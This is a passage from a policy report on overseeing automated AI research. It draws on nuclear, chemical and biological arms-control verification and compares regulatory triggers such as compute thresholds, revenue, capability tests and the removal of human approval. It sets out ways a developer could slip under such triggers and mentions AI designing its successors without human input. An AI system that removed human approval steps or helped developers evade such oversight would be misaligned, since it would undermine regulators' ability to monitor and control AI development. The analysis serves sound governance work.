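| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes, another meltdown might have ended the industry | Partly, since an incident brings calls for regulation but may also send customers to rivals |
| Few enough members to know each other | Yes, several dozen | Yes, about five in the United States |
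| Little competition between members | Yes, most had a local monopoly | No |
| Agreement on good practice | Largely, after years of running similar reactors | No, methods change every few months |
| An insurer that rewards safety | Yes | No equivalent for catastrophic harm |
| A regulator that can stop the work | Yes, the NRC | Not for internal research |

Competition is probably the biggest difference. A utility could let another utility's engineers into its control room because they couldn't take its customers. An Anthropic researcher who inspected OpenAI's training process would learn secrets worth billions of dollars, and Anthropic wouldn't even let the public see METR's best evidence. The inspectors would have to be people who didn't work for a rival, so peer inspection would lose much of what made it useful. The companies do have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023,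 which shares information and safety practices but doesn't inspect or grade its members.

The lack of a regulator is easier to fix. Karpf doubts that private evaluators can stay independent without one. He argues that evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there, and he compares the likely result to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approving Enron's misleading accounts.

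An AI version of INPO could still be worth starting now, since the companies could begin comparing how they monitor their agents without waiting for Congress. But when nuclear operators founded INPO, they did not have to rely on goodwill, because for nearly five years the NRC had held the power to close their plants.

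## What the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons shows

Controlling weapons is harder than regulating America's power reactors, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission never had to search for, because a government may hide an entire weapons factory from other governments. Even so, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee AI. IAEA inspectors check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. Amodei thinks cars, aircraft and drugs are a better comparison for now. But he wrote in June 2026 that the most powerful AI might come to look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and might then need stricter rules than those of the FAA-style regulator he was proposing.

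### The plan of 1946

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US State Department asked five consultants how the world could keep countries from building atomic bombs. David Lilienthal, the head of a government-owned power company, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. It worked for a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson, so its report is called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

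Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) describe in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* how they first looked for a way to make inspection work, but within two months agreed unanimously that a ban policed only by inspectors would fail. Countries use many of the same mines and plants for power as for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. They would also have to keep up with new methods, because they can't search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they don't know. The agency in charge would therefore have to do its own research and be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade it.

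Inspections would also have been hard to staff. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, nearly as many people as now evaluate AI full time. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers checking other people's accounts, which the consultants called an "immense and dreary task".

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority instead. It would control the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant and do all the research on atomic explosives, while countries and companies did the safer work under licence. Its staff would understand the technology because they would be developing it. Violations would also be easy to recognise, because if only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine breaks the rules, whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. They expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and wanted the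 authority to keep redrawing it.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) proposed something similar for AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. One international laboratory would develop the most advanced AI, and governments would forbid everyone else to do so. Inspectors could then treat any training run of similar size elsewhere as a violation. But the laboratory might still lose control of its own systems, and its members would have to trust one another with the results.

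In June 1946, the United States offered the United Nations a revised version of that year's plan. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs before controls began, but the United States wanted the controls first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Whichever country leads in AI would face much the same demand to give up its advantage before it could be sure its rivals would comply.

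Barnard and colleagues were hopeful mainly because bombs need uranium. They wrote that control would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from "clay or iron". Some of their other technical judgements have not held up. They thought additives could make plutonium unsuitable for bombs, but the IAEA now treats almost all plutonium as usable in a weapon. They saw no foreseeable way to sustain the sun's fusion reactions on Earth, and six years later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb still needs a fission bomb to set it off, however, so uranium and plutonium remained essential. A control system can survive surprises like these as long as nobody can make the weapon without the material it controls.

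### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. Each country declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves every facility. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample, and rely on seals and cameras between visits.

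Inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. How soon inspectors need to notice a loss depends on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors also watch for small diversions that add up to a significant quantity. Small changes to an AI model can add up in a similar way under a licence that exempts them.

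Inspectors can't detect every loss of material from a plant's accounts, even at a plant they know well. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within half a percent. Then 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities, could go missing within the margin of error. Inspectors use the seals and cameras partly to make up for this.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

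Before the Gulf War, inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The facilities they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992) in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. After Iraq lost the war in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Iraq then admitted that it had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium and had worked on three methods of enriching it.

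Physical evidence revealed the programme. At a site called Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to be making transformers, inspectors noticed a much larger electricity supply than that work would have needed. Reconnaissance photographs then showed that Iraqis had dug up large metal discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of America's wartime bomb project studied pictures of Tarmiya, and the evidence pointed to calutrons, machines that separate uranium with huge magnets. At a military camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment.

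The United States had abandoned calutrons decades earlier, and some commentators dismissed them as obsolete. Thorne concluded that inspectors shouldn't rule out any method, because a country that wants a bomb may not care what the process costs. A company hiding its AI research might likewise choose a wasteful method that overseers had stopped looking for.

Robert Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the IAEA had no centrifuge experts on its staff. He adds that its special team for Iraq would almost certainly not have found the enrichment plants without American satellite images and specialists. This supports the 1946 view that inspectors need first-hand knowledge of the technology. It also suggests a cheaper solution than running an international laboratory, since the IAEA could borrow people who had worked in national ones. An AI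 inspectorate could borrow researchers too, but nearly all the people with recent experience work for the companies it would inspect.

Inspectors did better with North Korea in 1992, when they could not reconcile its first nuclear declaration with the evidence. The IAEA counts this among the breaches it identified. But detection did not stop North Korea, which refused a special inspection in 1993 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

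PNNL, a US government laboratory, writes that Iraq and North Korea helped show that the IAEA was not equipped to find undeclared work. Inspectors had been checking whether a country's declaration was correct, but they also needed to know whether it was complete. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must report on more activities, including uranium mining, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Countries can choose whether to accept the protocol, and Iran has never ratified it.

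Inspectors can also be right and have no effect. In 2003 they reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and a later American search confirmed the inspectors' findings.

### When inspectors lose access

Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Four Western governments complained that the IAEA had lacked "continuity of knowledge" for a year and a half. This can happen quickly. Iran declared one enrichment plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where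 the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

A gap like this would damage oversight of AI research more. Uranium in storage will weigh the same when inspectors return, so they can at least try to match it with their old records. Inspectors who returned to a frontier developer after 18 months would find different models, different training methods and perhaps different people in charge.

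The countries with the most advanced AI are also the ones that nuclear inspectors examine least. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, accept inspections only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements (Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). An AI agreement modelled on these safeguards would be of little use if the United States and China exempted their own leading developers.

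Great powers have sometimes accepted more intrusive inspection. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The Americans could X-ray containers leaving the factory that were large enough to hold a banned missile. The arrangement lasted 13 years, through the collapse of the Soviet Union. But the inspectors only had to recognise missiles of a certain size, not understand how the factory designed new ones.

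### Chemical weapons and trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members must destroy their chemical weapons and may not make new ones, as Chemistry World's *World's declared stockpiles of chemical weapons destroyed as US finishes the job* explains. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. Inspectors can't check the intentions behind every chemical in every factory, so the convention also lists chemicals in three schedules, which inspectors use to decide where to look.

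| Schedule | What is on it | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin | A country may have no more than one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection |
| 2 | Ingredients of weapons that industry uses in modest amounts | Factories above a set output declare their work and accept inspections |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene for plastics | Factories that make more than 30 tonnes a year declare it and may receive inspectors |

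This combination of a broad ban and narrower lists has worked fairly well. Diplomats added the Novichok family of nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England, but the broad ban already made it illegal to use a Novichok as a weapon. For AI, lawmakers could ban a closed loop in general terms and keep a separate list of activities that companies must declare. Officials could update the list as methods change.

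Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared factories at a few days' notice. Companies worried that the visits would expose their trade secrets, so the negotiators devised "managed access", which lets a company cover unrelated equipment, lock away papers and switch off computer screens. The inspectors' instruments can be set to compare a sample only with a library of relevant chemicals, so the inspectors learn whether a banned substance is present but not the company's recipe. Inspectors of AI companies might similarly use software that reports whether a training run broke a limit without showing them the code. This would help only with limits that software can measure.

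Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. In the convention's first 25 years, nobody demanded one. A demand implies an accusation, which might reveal secret intelligence, turn out to be wrong or provoke a challenge in return. Nuclear inspectors have had the same trouble with special inspections, which the IAEA has sought only in Romania and North Korea. Kelley thinks the agency has effectively forfeited the right to them by not using it. An AI law could reduce the problem by having inspectors choose some sites at random, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

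The convention's greatest success is the destruction of the stockpiles that countries declared. On 7 July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition, OPCW (2023) confirmed that no declared weapons remained. Since 1997 its inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes (OPCW). Countries that had no further use for the weapons could prove to one another that they had destroyed them, which is much easier than proving that nobody has hidden any.

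Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces later used sarin and chlorine. It took the fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 to expose and address more of what Syria had left undeclared. In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs that his government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction since 2014.

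### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Members may not develop or keep germs and toxins as weapons, though they may study them for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The convention has no inspectorate, only a support office of a few people in Geneva. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

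The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention but expanded its own weapons programme at about the time the convention took effect. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, many of them for Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989 and told British intelligence about the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory when the anthrax escaped.

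Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years drafting a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch determined cheats and might expose company secrets and work on defences against biological attack. They had a point, because a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory. But inspectors in Iraq had already uncovered a biological weapons programme by tracing imports of tens of tonnes of growth medium, a food for bacteria, which was far more than Iraq's hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. The inspectors had unusually strong powers, but looking for purchases that don't fit the official explanation would also suit a search for hidden computing power.

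In both countries, people inside the programme provided some of the best evidence. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programme, defected in 1995, Iraq released many documents it had been withholding. Kelley adds that reports by the nuclear programme's safety department helped inspectors to map its sites, because the department had to provide firefighters for all of them. An AI company's security staff might similarly know about all its projects, including any it had not declared.

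### Research where the results are dangerous

American oversight of research on dangerous germs may be a closer match for AI research than any weapons treaty, because scientists can do harm by publishing what they learn. American laboratories must register with the government to keep certain germs and toxins, including anthrax, and their staff need a security check. This system works for physical samples but is little help once somebody has published how to make them.

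In 2011, two research teams altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government had paid for the work, but its advisory board on biosecurity examined the findings only when the teams wanted to publish them. The board first asked the journals to leave out details of the methods. In 2012, after the scientists revised their papers, the board changed its mind and the journals published both. By then the experiments were over and other scientists had heard about the results, so all that remained to decide was how widely to share them.

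The government has since tried to review such work in advance. In 2014 it paused funding for some experiments that might make flu and related viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review. Only a few projects reached the reviewers. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office criticised the rules for not explaining when officials should "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment would produce a more dangerous virus. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to write a new policy within 120 days, a deadline they missed.

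AI regulators could easily run into the same difficulties. Scientists and their institutions were usually the first to judge whether an experiment needed review, just as an AI company would probably be the first to judge whether a change to its training method was major. Officials halted the research in 2025 before deciding which experiments could resume or on what terms, and a government that stopped AI research in an emergency could do the same.

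Rules attached to government grants also miss privately funded research. In 2017, news broke that a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA it had ordered by mail. An American drug company had paid for the work, so the rules for US government grants did not apply, even though critics thought the method might help someone recreate smallpox. Private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI research, so conditions on government grants would cover very little of it.

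### How AI compares

Some of the conditions that help weapons inspectors also exist in AI, but seldom in full.

| Condition | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Yes, uranium and plutonium | Partly, some ingredients | No, germs multiply | Partly, advanced chips |
| Visible facilities | Often, though Iraq hid several | Some, among ordinary factories | Few, ordinary laboratories will do | Large data centres, but not what runs in them |
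| Clear forbidden act | Making a bomb, but enrichment has peaceful uses | Yes for sarin, less so for ingredients | Depends on the purpose | Not yet agreed |
| Civilian value | High for power, none for bombs | High for ingredients, almost none for nerve agents | High, especially in medicine | Very high, often from the same models |
| Speed of change | Years or decades | Years | Months or years | Weeks or months |
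| Main actors | States | Mostly states | States, laboratories and possibly terrorists | A few companies, mostly in two countries |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Only a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, can make the most advanced ones, and they depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Governments could therefore keep a register of who buys the chips. A large data centre also uses as much electricity as a town, so it would be hard to hide.

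Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system of inspections around this. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to check that the snapshots matched the record. Suppose a secret project uses 1 percent of a country's chips and leaves a trace on every one of them. If inspectors examine *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one trace is

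1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With 300 chips, the chance is 95 percent. But if better methods mean the project needs only 0.1 percent of the country's chips, the chance falls to 26 percent.

Advances in technique are a bigger problem for AI inspectors than for nuclear ones. Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be roughly enough for a bomb in ten years, whereas a limit on computing power goes out of date as training methods improve.

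Nuclear accounting is an even worse fit for model weights. It works because stolen plutonium is missing from where it ought to be. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors could count every model a company had and find nothing wrong. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a drive the size of a phone. Good security can make theft harder, but an inspector can't prove that no other copy exists. A new training method is even easier to move, since a researcher may be able to remember it.

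An overseer of AI companies would also have much less time to detect a violation. Nuclear inspectors need to visit some facilities only occasionally because turning the material there into a bomb would take months. A company whose AI already designs and runs its experiments could fully automate the research by removing the last human approval step, which might take minutes. Even monthly inspections would probably come too late, so an overseer would have to watch continuously or make the approval step hard to remove.

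Rules are clearest when they ban something that has little use except as a weapon. Governments gave up little of commercial value when they banned sarin. Automated AI research is more like uranium enrichment, which supplies both power stations and bombs, because the same AI agents can produce a better medical model and a more dangerous successor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with this overlap by promising its members help with peaceful nuclear energy. An AI treaty could offer members access to powerful models, but if those models were good at AI research, sharing them would spread the ability the treaty was meant to control.

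AI is easier to control than weapons in one respect, because most of its leading developers are companies. A national government can search a company's offices, fine it and close it down. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that, unlike in domestic regulation, no outside authority can force a state to obey an arms control agreement, so states mostly rely on reciprocity. The failures in Iraq and Syria are therefore good evidence that an international ban would be difficult, but weaker evidence against a national licensing law. The advantage would disappear if a government ran a secret project itself or protected the company that did.

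### The published argument over the comparison

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) defends the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI. Inspectors in both fields would have to check governments as well as companies, protect secrets, outwit well-funded opponents and keep track of equipment that also has peaceful uses. The main difference it identifies is political, in that states would probably accept less expense and intrusion when the checks were for AI. They gave AI's security risks a fairly low priority in 2023, although that could change as the risks became more pressing. The leaders' call in September 2026 for an institution that could "enable verification" is a sign of such a change, but the American and Chinese governments did not join it.

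A more recent paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), emphasises that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are studying models' internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

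This is a serious objection to any agreement that requires inspectors to certify that a model is safe. It is a weaker objection to one that only requires them to count chips, compare records and check whether a declared limit has been exceeded. Nuclear inspectors mostly check whether material is where a government says it is, and they don't have to predict whether that government will start a war. An AI treaty would be easier to verify if its inspectors had equally limited questions to answer.

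Inspectors need access to answer even modest questions. Those who uncovered Iraq's weapons programme could enter any building and question anyone, and they spent about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995. Iraq accepted those terms because it had just lost a war, whereas the United States and China would have to accept inspections of their leading AI developers voluntarily.

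## What would trigger the rules

Before inspectors can ask for access, a law has to specify whom they may inspect. It does this with a trigger, a measurable condition that brings a company, a model or an activity under a rule. Without one, companies can't tell in advance whether they need an audit or a licence, and officials could single out companies they dislike.

Automated AI research is hard to define as a trigger for the rules because so much ordinary software work resembles it. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 47 percent of software developers used AI tools every day. AI may write most of a bank's code even though no one there is trying to build a better AI model. A law that covered any use of AI to improve AI would also apply to a hospital whose programmers used a coding assistant to adjust a model that reads X-rays.

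California's legislators want a trigger that is simple, that a company can apply before it trains a model, and that outsiders can verify. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions in SB 53 with these aims in mind. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The aims are sensible, but the easiest things to measure, such as computing power, are weak evidence of who is doing the research.

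### Doubts about red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and three American universities about recursive self-improvement. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that the researchers were split on red lines, the thresholds that should make a government act. A precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits an uncertain risk less well. Bodkin and colleagues quote one interviewee as saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that people worry about.

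Field counts 20 of the 25 researchers as ranking automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, while Bodkin and colleagues, citing a chart in the study, count 14 who ranked it a serious or primary risk. But 16 expressed some scepticism that the gains would lead to further gains. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. People who disagree this much about where the process leads are unlikely to agree on at what point it becomes dangerous.

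Some interviewees suggested watching for top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since announced models that reached that level, but neither company has fully automated the process of using AI to build better AI. A government that had chosen Olympiad performance as its trigger would have had to act too early or quietly change the trigger.

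All the interviewees agreed that the government needs to see more of what companies are doing and get better at forecasting AI's abilities. Only 4 of the 20 who addressed the question expected companies to offer the public a model capable of AI research. That is a good reason to avoid triggers that depend on public release.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the National Law Review explains. New York and Illinois take the same approach. A company plans its computing power well in advance, so it usually knows before training whether it will exceed the threshold, and an auditor can check its records afterwards.

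The figure no longer separates the best models from the rest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Four days earlier, David Sacks had said that leading models were trained with near 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

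Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there points out that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, such as Claude Mythos, used more. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53. But the California Legislature's text says the summaries Anthropic must send the state concern internal use of its "frontier models", so they need not cover a powerful model below the threshold.

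California's SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its count includes the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a company might use a large model to generate training data for a small one and count only the small one's training. Under both rules, running a model adds nothing to its total, even if a thousand copies run experiments for a month.

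A fixed computing threshold also becomes less accurate over time. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross it, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns, including some far behind the leaders. Meanwhile, better methods let the leaders build equally capable models with less computing, so those models could fall below the threshold. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that this efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two.

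Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would thus gain about two years. Sacks complained that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses this threshold, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure weakens the complaint for now, because the frontier is closer to 10²⁵ than Sacks thought, but his worry about start-ups that will cross the threshold later remains.

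### Revenue and spending

Revenue is easy to verify because companies already report it to tax authorities, but a $500 million revenue threshold by itself would also cover supermarket chains. SB 53 avoids this by using revenue only to identify the large companies among developers already above the computing threshold. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that legislators raised the revenue figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns.

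A revenue threshold also misses companies that have nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product.

A spending trigger is closer to the activity being regulated. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. California's SB 27 counts both computing and staff pay towards its $1 billion threshold for frontier research. To be covered, a company must also have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Lifland and colleagues.

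Spending thresholds also go out of date quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The company now spends $1 billion every nine or ten days, though part of that goes to serving customers.

The split between research and serving customers is also the easiest part to manipulate. A company could label experiments as product work or pay an independent contractor to run them. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, but an independent contractor isn't an affiliate. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job so auditors can see what it was for. They concede that their basic method is not robust enough for companies under pressure to cheat, but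 think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

### Tested capability

A capability trigger applies to any model that scores high enough on tests of research skill, so it can cover an efficient model that falls below a threshold based on computing power. But nobody knows a model's score until the model exists, and the trigger would also cover a company that used a high-scoring model only to answer customers' questions.

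AI systems are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure reliably. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by itself, based on how long they would take a human. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, which METR considered near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. If a law had set its threshold at 40 hours, nobody could have shown reliably whether the model had crossed it.

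The score also depends on how much computing power the tester lets the model use. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, shows that AI agents can solve harder tasks when the usual caps are raised. A company could test a model with little computing power, report a score below the line, and then give the same model far more computing power for its own research.

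OpenAI's safety framework already includes a threshold for self-improvement. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company's GPT-5.5 documentation listed outside evaluators for every danger it tracked except this one. It suggests setting the threshold at a model that can write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a task that would take a good researcher about two months. That is more concrete, but reviewers often disagree about which papers are good enough, and a company could choose topics that suited its model.

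Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss doesn't depend on test questions that become too easy as models improve. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they do research.

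### The share of research done by AI

A law could instead apply once AI did a set share of a company's research, such as half. Anthropic would be far above or far below that threshold, depending on what officials counted. AI writes more than 80 percent of the code that the company adopts, according to Ginns and colleagues. Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development work but led only 26 percent.

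On the scale behind these figures, AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. An engineer could move the same work into a lower category by breaking one general request into five detailed ones.

A percentage also doesn't reflect the size of the operation. A three-person start-up whose agents do 95 percent of the work on a small model would exceed almost any limit. A company whose agents did as much work as its 2,000 researchers combined would reach only 50 percent.

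AI's share of the work also doesn't show how much faster the research is going. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was much higher, but a regulator would still need separate figures for the share of work and the pace of progress.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and where the computing power goes. Chan and colleagues find that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, which supports using several. But Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which such figures would trigger limits. If a figure did, companies would have a strong reason to make it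 look smaller.

### The removal of human approval

On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which an AI model can design its own successor "without human input". A trigger based on that description would not cover ordinary coding assistants.

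It would also not yet apply to the largest companies. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company has largely automated the training of experimental models but people still direct the experiments. But the trigger could apply to hobbyists. Field describes a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes some code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change and starts again. Such a loop is harmless when the model is small.

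As with a ban on closed loops, a company could get around the rule by having a person approve everything. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, describes a stage of AI adoption where people tell agents what they want and look only at exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying Anthropic is "pushing toward" it. Lawyers could argue for years about whether someone who looks only at exceptions has approved the rest.

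The rules would be clearer if they listed the decisions that need a person's approval, as Ginns and colleagues do for changes that are hard to reverse. Inspectors could then check the company's logs for the name of the person who approved each decision.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson tries to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and asks which configurations need stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations is promising because the same model can serve as a coding assistant at one company and run a research programme at another. The work is at an early stage. The institute launched it in August 2026 with an $875,000 grant, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

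*When AI Starts Building Itself* (2026), a Chinese essay from the Economic Observer's commentary account, proposes sorting the use of AI in AI development into five tiers. Ordinary research assistance needs no extra limits. A system that optimises something towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs. If AI proposes its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure, the company must restrict its resources and submit to outside tests. If AI does most of the research, the company needs a special licence and continuous audits. The essay would in principle forbid unsupervised development of a closed loop. The tiers avoid a jump from no rules to a ban, but regulators would have to defend four boundaries instead of one.

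### One company under different triggers

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 8 × 10²⁵ operations. The company never releases the model but uses it to run most of its experiments. Staff still approve the design of each successor, and the company has never trained anything larger.

| Trigger | Does it catch the company? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations (SB 53) | No | The model is 20 percent below the line |
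| More than 10²⁵ operations (EU) | On paper | The model is eight times over, but the main duties begin with release |
| Revenue above $500 million, alone | Yes | The company earns four times that |
| 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue (SB 53's large developers) | No | It fails the computing condition |
| 10²⁵ operations and $1 billion in research spending (SB 27) | Probably | It qualifies if its frontier research costs more than half its revenue |
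| A test of research ability | Only if someone tests the model | Outsiders may not know the model exists |
| Half of research done by AI | Depends on the definition | AI runs most experiments but may not choose them |
| No human approval of a successor | No | Staff approve the design |

Under SB 53, this company wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or send the state anything about its internal use. Since later training counts towards the total, the law would apply if the company trained the same model for slightly more than another 2 × 10²⁵ operations. It could avoid that by stopping just short and training a new, more efficient model from scratch. A rule requiring human approval for each large experiment might cover the company when a rule about successors would not.

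### A formula or a regulator's judgement

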